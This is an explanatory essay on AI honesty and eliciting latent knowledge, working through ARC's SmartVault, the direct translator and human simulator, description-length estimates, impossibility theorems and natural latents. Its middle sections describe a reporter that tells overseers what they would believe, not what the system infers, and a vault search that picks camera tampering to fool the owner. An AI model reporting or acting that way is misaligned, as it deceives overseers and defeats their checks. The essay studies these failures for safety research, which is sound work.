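# Honesty and the translation of an AI system's world model into human concepts

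## What an honest report requires of a system with its own model of the world

Honesty means saying only what one believes, for an AI system as for a person. People mostly hold their beliefs in something close to the terms they speak in, but an AI system may not. Training adjusts many numerical parameters until the system predicts its data well, and nothing in that process forces the resulting internal variables to match human words. A system's *world model* is the structure it uses to infer what is happening and predict what comes next. An *ontology* is the set of variables and categories in which a system or a person represents the world. When a system's variables do not line up simply with human concepts (an *ontology mismatch*), nothing inside the system directly answers an English question about a diamond or a burglar. Something has to translate between the two sets of terms before the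 system can answer honestly.

A common hope in AI safety is that making a system honest is a much smaller task than giving it good values. The task may not be so small if translating the system's world model into human concepts requires a long and intricate specification.

### The SmartVault

The standard example comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary building called the SmartVault, full of sensors and actuators, that protects a diamond from thieves. The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot work the actuators well enough to stop a sophisticated robbery, so an AI system works them. Its core is a *predictor*, a trained model that takes the camera's observations and a candidate sequence of actions and predicts the video the camera will show if the vault carries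 them out. People watch predicted videos and judge whether the diamond seems safe. Another model learns to predict their judgments, and a search procedure looks for action sequences that this model scores highly.

People grade the video rather than the room itself. Some action sequences end with a diamond on the screen because they swap in a fake or tamper with the camera, and nothing in the search excludes them. More cameras would make tampering harder, but Christiano and colleagues do not want to rely on that, partly because the owner would be adding sensors to protect the diamond from her own security system.

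If the predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will keep showing a diamond after a robber has left with the real one, its computation must reflect the tampering somewhere. *Latent knowledge* is what a system has inferred about facts its questioners cannot observe. To extract it, ARC proposes a *reporter*, a second output attached to the predictor that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in human language. If the owner could ask "Is the diamond still in the room?" and receive what the predictor has actually inferred, she could reject the bad plan without understanding how the tampering worked.

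Christiano and colleagues admit that they have no formal definition of "knowledge", and they offer informal tests instead. Roughly, some feature of the predictor's computation must reliably track the fact, and this tracking must be part of the reason the predictions are accurate. A variable passes if it differs between "diamond present" and "diamond replaced by a fake" and the predictor would have got the video wrong without it. The tests leave many borderline cases, which the SmartVault example avoids by design, since everyone would agree that a diamond that has left the building is not in the room.

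### Honesty and truthfulness

One might think the owner should simply ask for the truth. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, separate the two requests with a pair of one-line definitions:

- Truthful: for every statement S, if the system states S, then S is true.
- Honest: for every statement S, if the system states S, then the system believes S.

An honest report can be false when the system itself is wrong. For example, a thief might take the diamond and fool both the camera and the predictor. The predictor infers that the diamond is still on its pedestal, so the reporter honestly answers "yes, it is there". A reporter with only the predictor's inferences to go on could give the correct answer only by luck.

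For public standards Evans and colleagues prefer truthfulness. An outsider can check it against the world without first settling what it means for a machine to believe something. It also closes a loophole: if false statements earn reward and only honesty is enforced, training may favour a system that comes to believe the falsehoods. These are good reasons wherever somebody can look up the right answer. The vault's owner can't, since her only view of the room is through the camera that the plan may have defeated. The most she can ask for is the predictor's best guess, faithfully passed on, and so honesty is the target that matters in this example. (A system that never speaks satisfies both definitions, so one also has to ask that it answer.)

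The definition of honesty leaves a step unstated, however. S is an English sentence, while whatever the predictor believes about the diamond is represented in its own variables. Determining whether the system believes S requires a rule connecting those variables to the sentence.

### A translation, worked through

That rule is a *translation*: a function from the predictor's variables to the values of human concepts. Christiano and colleagues give a simple one. The owner thinks about the diamond's whereabouts with a single variable, whose possible values include "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor has no such variable. It has one for each position (x, y, z) in space, and the value of each is whatever occupies that position. A short loop gets from one to the other:

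1. Go through the positions until one of them contains the diamond.
2. Check which of the owner's options that position falls under.
3. Set the owner's variable to that option.

The reporter can now answer as the owner would if her variable had the right value. The loop may take a long time to run because there are many positions, but its code is short and hardly grows as positions are added.

However, the loop relies on the predictor's variables having "diamond" among their values. If they recorded atoms instead, it would need a test for when a cluster of carbon atoms counts as a diamond. The program also needs the outline of the vault and the country's borders. And a robber's pack moves, so the program has to find the pack before it can check whether the diamond is inside, which a fixed list of coordinates can't do. None of this is hard, but such details determine whether a translation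 stays short once the concepts get richer than location.

*Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, an essay on the same problem, puts the general case in symbols. Let S′ be the set of possible histories of the world in the AI system's terms and S the set of possible histories in human terms. The translation is a map c from S′ to S. Given some observations ω and a question q, the intended answer is

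Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω))).

O′(s′) is what the sensors would show if s′ were the real history, and P′ is the system's probability distribution over histories. The system first works out which histories are likely given what the sensors showed. It then uses c to translate the result into human terms and answers q as natural language prescribes.

The map c loses information. If the system models bacteria and the human has no such concept, c keeps the fact that Alice is sick but drops the facts about the bacteria in her gut. So even a perfect translator would leave out much of the system's knowledge and report only the part that has a human counterpart. The Alignment Research Center, in *ARC's first technical report*, describes learning to map between the two models as the core difficulty of the problem.

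### Measuring the length of a translation

The usual measure of how much it takes to specify something is its *description length*, also called Kolmogorov complexity and written K(x), which is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints x and then halts. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, give the example of a string of ten thousand 1s, which contains very little information because a one-line program ("for i from 1 to 10,000, print 1") produces it. In contrast, nearly all strings of ten thousand fair coin tosses can't be described much more briefly than by writing them out, since fewer than one in a thousand has a program even ten bits shorter than the string itself.

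K depends on the choice of programming language, but the *invariance theorem* limits the difference. A Java program for x becomes a LISP program if you put a Java compiler written in LISP in front of it, so the two lengths differ by at most the size of a compiler, for any x. This constant becomes negligible as strings get longer, but it may not be negligible for one particular object, and Grünwald and Vitányi warn that a bare statement of the form "K(a) = b" does not mean very much. Kolmogorov, in a remark quoted in *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008), supposed that reasonable languages would agree to within hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. But Carlsmith, discussing simplicity arguments in his report *Scheming AIs*, says it is unclear when such constants matter. A sensible rule of thumb is to take seriously a claim that one specification is a million bits longer than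 another, and to give little weight to a difference of two hundred.

Also, no program can compute K(x) for every x. Finding a short program for x shows that K(x) is at most that program's length, but failing to find one shows very little, because a shorter program may exist that nobody has thought of. A working example could therefore establish that a translation is short, while the case that it is long has to rest on indirect argument.

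The most important quantity for honesty is the *conditional description length* K(x|y), the length of the shortest program that prints x when given y as input, not counting the length of y. Let x be the ten thousand coin tosses again, and let y be the same sequence with every head and tail swapped. K(x) is about ten thousand bits, but K(x|y) is only a few, because the program just has to swap heads and tails back.

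Two rough estimates by Carlsmith show how much the two kinds of length can differ for a concept like honesty. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses at most one per cent of them for concepts of that complexity, and has at least ten thousand such concepts. Storing the concept then takes at most about a million parameters. Once the concept is stored, other parts of the model can refer to it by an address, and fifty bits are enough to give each of 2^50 concepts (about a quadrillion) its own address. Both figures are defensible measures of the concept's size, but the first counts what it takes to build the concept, while the second assumes the model already has it. Neither estimate includes the translation of the system's own variables into English, because a system might store a good concept of honesty, as something people value and sometimes lack, without any component that does this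 translation.

So "the translation is short" has no definite meaning until we specify what information is already given. T stands for the translation, P for the predictor, and H for a model of how people think and use words. We need to distinguish three lengths, and the example of the diamond's location shows what each must include.

| Given for free | Length | What the program must still contain |
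|---|---|---|
| Nothing | K(T) | The loop, the layout of the predictor's variables, the outline of the vault, the country's borders and a test for a robber's pack |
| The predictor | K(T\|P) | The loop, plus directions to the places in the predictor that already represent walls, borders and packs |
| The predictor and a model of humans | K(T\|P, H) | A procedure for matching people's words to the predictor's variables, in place of the finished list of matches |

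An extra input can't lengthen the shortest program by more than a small constant, since the program can ignore it. But the input may not shorten the program much.

Which length matters depends on how the translation is specified. The first applies to an engineer writing it by hand without access to the predictor, which nobody proposes. The second roughly applies to a reporter trained on top of a finished predictor. The third becomes relevant because a good predictor probably already contains a model of people. The SmartVault's predictor, for example, has to predict what robbers will do. Christiano and colleagues think it plausible that a reporter could reuse that model. If so, the second length exceeds the third by little more than the length of the instructions for finding the model inside the predictor.

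### The claim that honesty is compact

Honesty looks like a single rule, "say what you believe", while good values look like a long list that includes fairness, suffering, promises and privacy, with exceptions and trade-offs throughout. The claim under test is that this appearance is right, and that honesty is therefore a much more compact target than good values for anyone trying to train or specify an AI system.

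Versions of this idea appear in both works that supplied the definitions above. Evans and colleagues suggest that truthfulness may be a useful stepping stone because it is a clearer and narrower objective than alignment, the project of building systems that help people achieve their goals. Christiano and colleagues call eliciting latent knowledge much narrower than alignment because it sets aside, among other things, the complexity of human values. Neither claim is about the number of bits needed to specify honesty. A narrow research problem can still have a long solution, and Christiano and colleagues also set aside the problem of defining "honesty". The honesty rule fits on one line as a formula, but the word "believes" in it depends on the translation, so the translation's length should be counted as part of the rule's.

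How large that item is, and whether it is a well-defined item at all, divides opinion four ways:

1. The translation is short, because a system that predicts our world well will already have variables close to our concepts, and little remains beyond saying which is which.
2. The translation is long, possibly longer than a program that merely predicts what a person watching the camera would answer, so that training which favours simplicity may produce the wrong reporter.
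3. No single translation is correct, because more than one way of matching a system's variables to human concepts may fit everything we could check.
4. Honesty needs only part of the translation, enough to answer questions that people already understand and that have unambiguous answers, such as whether the diamond is in the room.

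## Two reporters that training cannot tell apart

All four positions assume that training should produce a reporter that applies the translation. But a different reporter, which ignores most of what the predictor has inferred, can give the same answers to every question that people can check. Training on those answers gives no clear reason to expect one reporter rather than the other, even if the translation were trivial.

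### The Bayes-net test case

Christiano and colleagues describe the two reporters in a deliberately simple setting, where the predictor reasons with a *Bayes net*, a diagram of variables connected by arrows. An arrow from "a robber enters" to "the diamond is on its pedestal" means that the diamond's position depends on whether a robber enters. Each variable also has a table of probabilities, with one row for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. Simulating the model forwards is easy because you draw values from the top of the diagram down. Working backwards from an observation is much harder because you have to weigh every combination of causes that might have produced it.

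The SmartVault's predictor has a very large net. Some of the net's variables may be high-level (whether the diamond is in the room) and others low-level (the voltage on a particular wire). The predictor takes the first stretch of video and a proposed sequence of actions as fixed, calculates probabilities for all the other variables, and outputs only those for the second stretch of video. Any tampering it has inferred shows up in the probabilities it doesn't output.

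The people who write the training labels also have a Bayes net, with their own variables. They see both stretches of video and the actions, infer what probably happened, and use the relevant variables to answer each question.

The *direct translator* answers in three steps:

1. It takes the probabilities that the predictor has calculated for its own variables.
2. For each human variable that the question involves, it applies the function that gives this variable's value in terms of the predictor's variables.
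3. It answers from the resulting values, as a person would.

The *human simulator* shares only the last step:

1. It takes the first stretch of video, the actions and the predicted second stretch from the predictor, and nothing else.
2. It runs the human's inference on them, to find what a person who saw all this would conclude.
3. It answers from those conclusions.

So the direct translator fills in the human's variables with what she ought to believe given the predictor's inferences, and the human simulator fills them in with what she would in fact believe. (The terms are still in use. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), a proposal for training language models under oversight of varying quality, frames the problem with the same pair.)

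Christiano and colleagues don't expect a real AI system to be one tidy Bayes net. They look for any possible world in which a training strategy fails, and a predictor that works this way is possible. They also doubt that a messier predictor would make honesty easier to train. This is a reasonable way to test a strategy that is supposed to work whatever training produces, but it can only show that the wrong reporter might appear, not how often it would.

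### The same difference in symbols

The formula for the intended answer in the previous section was Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω))), where the primed symbols belong to the AI's model and c translates its histories of the world into human ones. The human's own answer has the same form without the primes and without c:

HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω)).

Here s, P and O are the human's counterparts of s′, P′ and O′. (In the table of lengths, P stood for the predictor.) An idealised human looks at the observations ω, updates her probabilities, and answers. Writing down this procedure requires P and O but no correspondence between the two models.

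In a sense the human simulator does translate the AI's histories into human ones, since you can compose its steps into a single map:

c\*(s′) = P(s | O(s) = O′(s′)).

The map c\* takes a history in the AI's terms, computes what the cameras would show, and outputs what a person would infer from that. Suppose two histories in the AI's model produce identical video, but in one the diamond is on its pedestal and in the other a thief has it and the camera is playing a recording. The map c sends the first to "diamond present" and the second to "diamond gone, camera hacked". Because c\* depends only on the video, it sends both to the same probabilities, with nearly all the weight on "diamond present".

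Christiano and colleagues concede that they can't say precisely what "the function that gives the human variable's value" should be, or even why we should expect such functions to exist. Intuitively, the predictor's net and the human's net each correspond to reality in some way that makes their forecasts accurate, and the translation goes from the predictor's net to reality and from there to the human's net. To show that the problem doesn't depend on this vagueness, they also construct an example where the right translation is beyond dispute.

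The example is set in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to a few fixed rules about their neighbours. The predictor tracks individual cells. The people in this world see only the total number of live cells in each block of 1000 by 1000, and they explain the changing counts with a short list of objects. One object, D, adds five to the count and drifts diagonally. Suppose someone asks for the probability that a D will be at a certain place at a certain time. The direct translator looks up the pattern of cells that makes a D and adds up the predictor's probability for every history in which that pattern is there at that time. The human simulator turns each history into block counts, works out which objects a person would infer from them, and averages the results. The two answers will differ whenever some other arrangement of cells produces the same counts as a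 D.

### What each reporter answers

Some invented numbers show how far apart the answers can be. Before she watches the predicted video, the SmartVault's owner gives the diamond a 0.95 chance of still being in the room once the plan has run. She takes it that a diamond in the room will always appear on camera. She also allows a 0.01 chance that an absent diamond would appear there anyway, because of a fake or a doctored feed. The video shows the diamond, so by Bayes' rule her probability that it is really there becomes

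(0.95 × 1) / (0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.01) = 0.95 / 0.9505 ≈ 0.9995.

This plan involves tampering with the camera in a way she can't see. The predictor has inferred the tampering and gives the diamond a 0.02 chance of being in the room. When asked whether the diamond is there, the direct translator gives a probability of 0.02 and answers "no", while the human simulator gives 0.9995 and answers "yes".

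The table sets this case beside two ordinary ones, again with invented numbers.

| Scenario | Camera shows | Predictor's probability that the diamond is there | Owner's probability | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quiet night | Diamond | 0.999 | 0.9995 | Yes | Yes |
| An open theft | Empty pedestal | 0.001 | 0 | No | No |
| Hidden tampering | Diamond | 0.02 | 0.9995 | No | Yes |

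Being more suspicious of the camera would lower the owner's answer only a little. If she thinks an absent diamond has an even chance of appearing on camera, her answer falls to 0.95 / 0.975, or about 0.974. If she thinks the camera would show a diamond no matter what, she learns nothing from the video and her answer returns to 0.95. General suspicion of the camera can't take her below that starting point, because seeing a diamond can't count as evidence against its being there. She might have found a reason for doubt in the sequence of actions, but she can't follow it.

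The wrong reporter also changes which plans the SmartVault chooses. Suppose the search compares two plans by the reporter's average answer. The defence plan fights off the robber and keeps the diamond nine times in ten, and when it fails the camera shows an empty pedestal. Under the tampering plan, the camera is certain to show a diamond. The direct translator scores the defence plan at 0.90 and the tampering plan at 0.02. The human simulator also scores the defence plan at about 0.90, but it scores the tampering plan at 0.9995. A search guided by the human simulator will therefore choose tampering, which the owner added the reporter to prevent.

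### Equal scores in training

The obvious way to train a reporter is to use only questions that people can answer with confidence, and hope that it also answers harder ones honestly. In Christiano and colleagues' version, a weak AI operates the SmartVault during training, so people can follow everything that happens from the video and the actions. The AI may sometimes try to tamper with the camera, but only in ways that anyone would notice.

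At first sight, they find it plausible that this would work, because the predictor already has to build an understanding of the situation, and translating that understanding may be the most natural way to answer questions about it. However, the training data contain only scenarios like the first two rows of the table, where both reporters are right, so both score perfectly and nothing in the data favours either. Scenarios like the third row, where the reporters disagree, are missing because the people writing labels would get them wrong, which is also why the owner wanted a reporter in the first place.

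If some of those scenarios slip into the training data, training favours the human simulator over the direct translator. Suppose a convincing fake fools the labellers and they write "yes". The human simulator also answers "yes" and is rewarded, while the direct translator is penalised for correctly answering "no". Any systematic error in the labels has this effect, since a good enough model of the labellers will predict their errors too.

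Christiano and colleagues regard label errors as a serious but manageable problem, and suggest several ways to reduce them. Training could penalise an answer only when a person is confident that some alternative is better, so that the direct translator is not penalised in doubtful cases. An AI critic could point out ways in which a label might be mistaken, and the labeller could then decline to judge. If a few examples have a disproportionate influence on which reporter training produces, people could find them and recheck or discard them. The acceptable error rate depends on how much data the reporter needs. If it can learn from 10,000 examples, a rate well below one in 10,000 is low enough, but if it needs a billion, keeping all of them free of error requires a rate of around one in a billion. Christiano and colleagues are more worried that training cannot distinguish the two reporters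 even when every label is correct.

### Better labels, and a better simulator each time

Training would distinguish between the two reporters if some labels came from a source better informed than a person watching the video. Christiano and colleagues discuss three ways of getting such labels.

The simplest is to let a human operate the SmartVault, try to fool the people watching, and then write the labels herself, because she understands her plan better than any observer. Suppose the camera has a hundred software vulnerabilities that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42, and builds her plan around number 9. An observer who looks for tampering thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds that nobody has exploited them, and concludes that nothing is wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer will get the label wrong, while the direct translator will get it right.

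But this training data doesn't rule out a slightly better simulator. The observer would have understood everything the operator knows about vulnerability 9 if she had thought of it, so that knowledge lies within the human Bayes net. A reporter could therefore simulate a much more thorough observer who checks all hundred vulnerabilities. Perfectly thorough inference isn't feasible (the operator might encrypt a message, for example, and an observer would take far too long to recover it), but the reporter only has to do the best inference it can. It will miss the operator's trick only when the predictor also misses it, and then the direct translator answers wrongly too. So there is again no training example on which the direct translator does better. The two reporters give different answers only later, when the SmartVault finds an attack that depends on something missing from the human net,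 such as a fact about transistors that lets it corrupt the camera's memory under conditions that look innocuous to a person. The simulated observer can't detect this attack by reasoning more thoroughly, because she has no variable for the fact it depends on.

The next idea is to improve the human net. People extend their understanding by reading, experimenting and arguing, and AI assistants could greatly speed this up. Researchers have proposed several schemes for making such assistants trustworthy, mostly by breaking hard questions into parts small enough for a person to check. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that these schemes work perfectly. The operator can then use everything she has learned to design her tampering, and a reporter that simulates people with the old understanding will fail to match her labels.

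Their counterexample depends on how much computation it takes to acquire knowledge. The predictor learned by gradient descent, which adjusts a model's parameters a little at a time to improve its predictions. Science improves human understanding through changes that people can follow. Christiano and colleagues see no reason why these two processes should reach the same knowledge with the same amount of computation. For example, a future version of AlphaFold, the system that predicts the shapes of proteins, might take far more computation to train if it also had to explain why a protein folds as it does. If so, then with any realistic amount of computation, the predictor will know things that assisted humans don't. The bad reporter now simulates people with the best understanding that this amount of computation allows, and it will fail to report any tampering that relies on knowledge they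 lack.

This counterexample is the easiest to resist, because it depends on the demand that training an honest system should take only slightly more resources than training the system without honesty. Christiano and colleagues make this demand because they expect developers to skip any method that takes much more. They also acknowledge that someone might show that groups of people doing science could learn anything gradient descent can, though they don't see how such an argument would go.

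The last idea, *imitative generalisation*, avoids the race between gradient descent and science by using gradient descent to improve the human's Bayes net. It searches over changes she could make to the net and scores each one by how well she would predict the videos after adopting it, with a penalty for changes she finds improbable. The best-scoring net should then contain roughly what the predictor's net contains, and she can use it to operate the vault and write labels.

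This works if the new net adds to the old one, for instance by including the behaviour of transistors while leaving "diamond" and "robber" as they were. But the net that predicts best may have no variables for the diamond or the robber. (It may also keep the names and change what they stand for, which would be worse if nobody noticed.) Without those variables, the owner could forecast video very well but couldn't use the net to tell whether the diamond is in the room. This is the ontology mismatch of the previous section, now on the human side. People would need the translation in order to write the labels that were supposed to teach it to the reporter.

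Christiano and colleagues don't think this is hopeless. They compare it to aliens giving us the code of a simulation we live in and enough computing power to run it. Discovering the simulation's rules ourselves might have taken tens of thousands of years. With the code, we could perhaps match its parts to ordinary objects within a few years, and the correct match might be obvious once we found it. But they have no account of how people would recognise the correct match for any net that training might produce. They therefore turn from better data to regularisers, which are penalties that might favour the direct translator even when both reporters score equally.

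### The impossibility theorems

Each time the source of the labels got better, the bad reporter switched to simulating the better source. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove that something like this holds in general. They represent the training environment as a causal influence diagram, which is a Bayes net with two extra kinds of variable, one for the agent's decisions and one for the reward it receives. Their main definitions are these:

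- A variable is *observable* for someone if it feeds directly into that person's or system's decision. Otherwise it is *latent* for them.
- An agent is *robustly capable* on a set of circumstances if its behaviour earns the highest expected reward in every one of them.
- A *training strategy* consists of a reward that depends only on what the developers can observe, a way of collecting data, and a learning algorithm.
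- An answer is *honest* if it is the value that the agent's own model makes most probable, given what the agent has observed.

In the definition of honesty, "believes" means "would give as its best guess", so in the invented example, a probability of 0.02 makes "no" the honest answer. Friedl and colleagues point out that you could instead ask the agent for its probability or for an expected value, which would require a different definition of honesty.

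The running example is an AI weather reporter that uses station reports of temperature, rainfall and wind to answer questions. The developers see the same reports, so they can check an answer about the temperature and reward it if it is correct. But nobody has measured the sunshine, so no reward can depend directly on whether the sun was shining. The reporter may still have a good idea of whether it was, since sunshine affects the other measurements.

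Friedl and colleagues show that a sufficiently capable agent will always guess correctly if its observations are enough to settle the question, so its honest answers are exactly the true ones. Rewarding true answers would then be the same as rewarding honest ones, but somebody has to decide which answers are true. Friedl and colleagues call whoever or whatever decides this the evaluator, which could be a person, a committee or a piece of software. The agent earns its reward by matching the evaluator's best guess. An agent that always says what the evaluator would think is an *evaluation simulator*, which generalizes the human simulator by replacing the human with any process that produces feedback.

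By Theorem 5.1, every robustly capable agent is dishonest if the evaluator makes *learnable mistakes* in training, meaning that on some question the agent's best guess about the truth differs from its best guess about the evaluator's verdict. The agent gets the most reward by matching the verdict, so on that question it gives an answer it doesn't believe. Random mistakes don't have this effect. If an evaluator gets a random 5 per cent of yes-or-no answers wrong, the agent's best guess about the verdict is still its best guess about the truth. But if a certain kind of fake fools the evaluator nine times out of ten, "the diamond is there" becomes the answer with the highest expected reward whenever that fake appears.

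The proof covers the questions on which the evaluator is predictably wrong, and by itself says little about how the agent would answer others. It also applies only to agents that are exactly optimal in training. Real training stops short of that, and a mistake that turns up once in a billion examples would cost an honest reporter almost nothing. So the theorem doesn't rule out the hope of Christiano and colleagues that a training method with some built-in preference for honesty could survive a few errors. (There are technical conditions too. In particular, the agent's answer must not influence the part of the world that determines its reward.)

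Theorem 5.2 covers the case where the evaluator is always right in training but would be wrong in some circumstances outside it. Then a training strategy that is *indifferent* between robustly capable agents may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

Suppose an agent learns to say whether pieces of code are correct, using labels from a human engineer, and every label in training is right. The agent could be pursuing either of two rewards, one for saying whether the code is correct and one for saying what the engineer would say. Both rewards favour the same answers in training, so an agent that pursues the second is optimal there too. But if it is given code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to catch, it will answer "correct". If the training strategy may produce any agent that is optimal in training, it may produce this one.

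The theorem depends almost entirely on the condition of indifference. Friedl and colleagues call a strategy indifferent between two agents if, *for all the developers know*, it may output either of them. This describes the developers' knowledge as much as the algorithm, so a training method that in fact produced honest agents every time would still count as indifferent as long as nobody had a reason to expect it. Because the condition is so easy to meet, the conclusion is modest. Perfect feedback on the training examples can't make developers certain of an honest agent unless they also have some reason to think that their method favours honest agents among those that do equally well. The "impossibility" in the title refers to guaranteeing honesty from behaviour alone, and the theorem doesn't show that training is likely to produce the evaluation simulator.

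This still means that a perfect score under flawless feedback does not prove that a system is honest. To get further, developers have to make training distinguish between the two reporters. They could extend the training examples to cover all of the evaluator's blind spots, though the SmartVault's owner cannot do this. They could also add a regulariser, or let feedback depend on the agent's internals as well as its answers, which Friedl and colleagues recommend for future experiments. Gradient descent may itself favour one of the reporters, and experiments are needed to find out which.

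### The problem without any mismatch

Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent's model of the world contains the same variables as the true model. Developers and agent share a language in which every variable has a unique name, and a question names the variable it is about. This is their most important assumption for the question of translation, and they acknowledge that it sets ontology mismatch aside.

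So in their setting the translation takes almost no bits to specify. If someone asks about the sunshine, the honest agent finds the variable called "sunshine" and reports its most probable value. But developers may still get the evaluation simulator, because the evaluator's verdict is also a variable in the agent's model and is about as easy to look up. Even a translation of length zero would therefore not by itself make a system honest, since training would still have to select the reporter that uses it.

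A mismatch between the AI's world model and human concepts adds a separate difficulty. The direct translator needs the whole translation between them, however long it is, while the human simulator needs only the video, the actions and a model of how people think. If training favors reporters that are shorter to specify at all, the length of the translation could determine which of the two it finds.

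## The case that the translation is short

A predictor can't forecast the camera's video without keeping track of diamonds, walls and robbers in some form. If it already has a variable for each thing people talk about, the reporter only needs a list that pairs each word with its variable.

### Pointing at concepts

Such a list would be small. Researchers who study the insides of neural networks use the word *feature* for a pattern of activity that tracks some property of the input, such as the presence of a face in a picture. Suppose the predictor has about a million features and somebody has numbered them. Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one of 2^20 (1,048,576) things, so the address of a feature takes 20 bits. A vocabulary of 10,000 concepts then costs

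10,000 × 20 = 200,000 bits = 25,000 bytes.

That is 25 kilobytes, about as much as four thousand words of plain text. A predictor with a trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up two terabytes, or 80 million times as much. Even with the fifty-bit addresses in Carlsmith's estimate, the list would stay under 63 kilobytes. In the notation used earlier, the list's length is an estimate of K(T|P), the length of the translation given the predictor.

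The sum leaves out any concept that isn't a single feature. "Theft", for example, depends on who owns the diamond, who took it, and whether the owner agreed. The predictor may have a feature for each of these but none for theft. The reporter then has to specify a rule for combining them, and how much length this adds to the translation depends heavily on the kind of rule. The table gives illustrative figures.

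| How the concept depends on features | Bits per concept | 10,000 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| It is one feature out of a million | 20 | 25 kilobytes |
| It is a weighted sum of 100 features, with 8 bits for each weight | 2,800 | 3.5 megabytes |
| It follows an arbitrary rule on 20 yes-or-no features | about 1,049,000 | 1.3 gigabytes |

The last row is so large because an arbitrary rule needs a separate entry for each of the 2^20 combinations of its inputs. Real concepts are unlikely to be that irregular. A concept can depend on many variables and still have a very short translation if the dependence follows a pattern, as it does in the loop that locates the diamond. The pointer argument is strong for concepts that are single features or simple combinations of features, but it gives no estimate for other concepts.

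The sum also works only if a numbered list of features exists. A network's activity is a long row of numbers, and a feature is usually a direction in the space of all such rows. Writing out one direction in a space of 10,000 dimensions, at 8 bits per dimension, takes 80,000 bits, so 10,000 directions take 100 megabytes. A defender of the pointer argument could reasonably reply that description length doesn't include running time, so if a short program could extract the features from the predictor and put them in order, only the length of that program would count. But the program would have to find the features that people have words for.

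### Why the variables might line up

One reason to expect a short translation is the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, developed by the alignment researcher John Wentworth. Most of the detail in a physical system has no effect on anything far away. For example, to work out how hard the gas in a cylinder will push on a piston, you need only its temperature, volume and amount, not the position and speed of every molecule. Wentworth's hypothesis is that the world is full of summaries like these and that everyday human concepts mostly correspond to them. Very different minds would then learn much the same concepts, because these are the ones that are useful to keep track of. How far this holds for trained networks is an empirical question.

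With his colleague David Lorell, Wentworth has also proved a theorem about when two agents' variables *must* line up. Suppose that a predictor and a person assign the same probabilities to some observations, which come in two parts, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the observations with a hidden variable of its own. Call the predictor's variable V and the person's variable Z. The theorem has two conditions:

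- *Mediation*: once you know V, learning X₁ tells you nothing more about X₂.
- *Redundancy*: you can work out Z from X₁ alone, and you can also work it out from X₂ alone.

Therefore, Z is a function of V, so the predictor's variable can be translated into the person's. A variable that satisfies both conditions is a *natural latent*. If V and Z are both natural latents, each is a function of the other.

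The proof of the exact case is short. Once V is fixed, X₁ and X₂ are independent by mediation, and each determines Z by redundancy. If Z could still take more than one value, knowing X₁ would tell you which one, and therefore something about X₂, since X₂ determines the same value. That contradicts independence, so Z can't vary once V is fixed.

Real variables satisfy the conditions only approximately, but small errors do little harm. Measuring everything in bits,

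uncertainty(Z | V) ≤ uncertainty(Z | X₁) + uncertainty(Z | X₂) + leftover(X₁, X₂ | V).

The left-hand side is the average uncertainty that remains about the person's variable once you know the predictor's. The last term on the right is how much information X₁ still provides about X₂ once you know V.

Suppose a mint uses two moulds equally often. Coins from one mould land heads nine times in ten, and coins from the other land heads once in ten. You toss one coin 22 times and call the first eleven tosses X₁ and the last eleven X₂. A person thinks about which mould the coin came from (Z), while the predictor has a variable for the position of the coin's centre of mass (V), which fixes the chance of heads. Given that position, the first eleven tosses carry no information about the last eleven, so mediation holds exactly. Redundancy very nearly holds, because the majority result in either set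 of eleven identifies the wrong mould only about three times in 10,000. Each set leaves an average of about 0.0015 bits of uncertainty about the mould. So once you know the centre of mass, no more than about 0.003 bits remain of the original one bit of uncertainty. Although the person has no concept of a centre of mass and the predictor has no concept of a mould, there is a rule for translating one into the other.

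When both variables are natural latents, the rule is also short. If each has ten possible values, an exact translation matches them one to one. There are 10! (about 3.6 million) ways to do that, so specifying the right one takes about 22 bits. Adding 20 bits for the address gives 42 bits per concept, or a little over 52 kilobytes for 10,000 concepts. The pointer argument depends on results like this.

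However, the theorem's conditions can fail, sometimes in exactly the cases for which people want a reporter. The theorem applies only if the two agents make the same predictions. The SmartVault's owner and its predictor don't, because the predictor accounts for tampering that she can't see. If somebody were about to test the stone on the pedestal with a jeweller's instrument, she would predict that the test would show a diamond, and the predictor would predict that it would show a fake.

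Redundancy can also fail. It requires a fact to leave more than one trace, and some facts, such as a number inside a sealed envelope, leave only one. In the hidden-tampering case, neither half of the video shows whether the diamond is in the room. One could choose different observations, such as the light reflected from the left and right sides of the pedestal. But the theorem applies only if the predictor and the person both have these observations in their models, and matching them up is already part of the translation.

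If only mediation holds for the predictor's variable, the theorem still guarantees a function but puts no limit on its length. A record of the position of every atom in the room would satisfy mediation in many cases, and the function from that record to "diamond" could be long. An encrypted record would satisfy it equally well, and the function would then have to include the key or a way of finding it. The theorem is therefore good evidence that translations exist for concepts that leave many traces in the world. It is evidence that they are short only if the predictor has natural latents of its own, and a predictor with more computing power than it needs might not use them.

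### What each reporter has to contain

A short translation could still lose to something shorter. The direct translator's competitor is the human simulator, which at first sight looks much longer. The direct translator only has to specify the translation, while the human simulator needs the human's whole Bayes net and a procedure for inference in it. This intuition is behind one of the regularisers that Christiano and colleagues consider, a penalty on complex reporters.

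A toy calculation shows how large the difference could be. Suppose the owner's net has 1,000 yes-or-no variables, each with arrows coming in from five others. Naming the five takes 50 bits, since ten bits can pick out one variable in a thousand. The table of probabilities has 32 rows, and at 10 bits per row it takes 320 bits. The net as a whole therefore takes 370,000 bits, before counting the inference procedure. A direct translator that needed only one 20-bit address for each variable would take 20,000. (Christiano and colleagues' own reply is that the translator may have to grow with the predictor, while the simulator stays the same size.)

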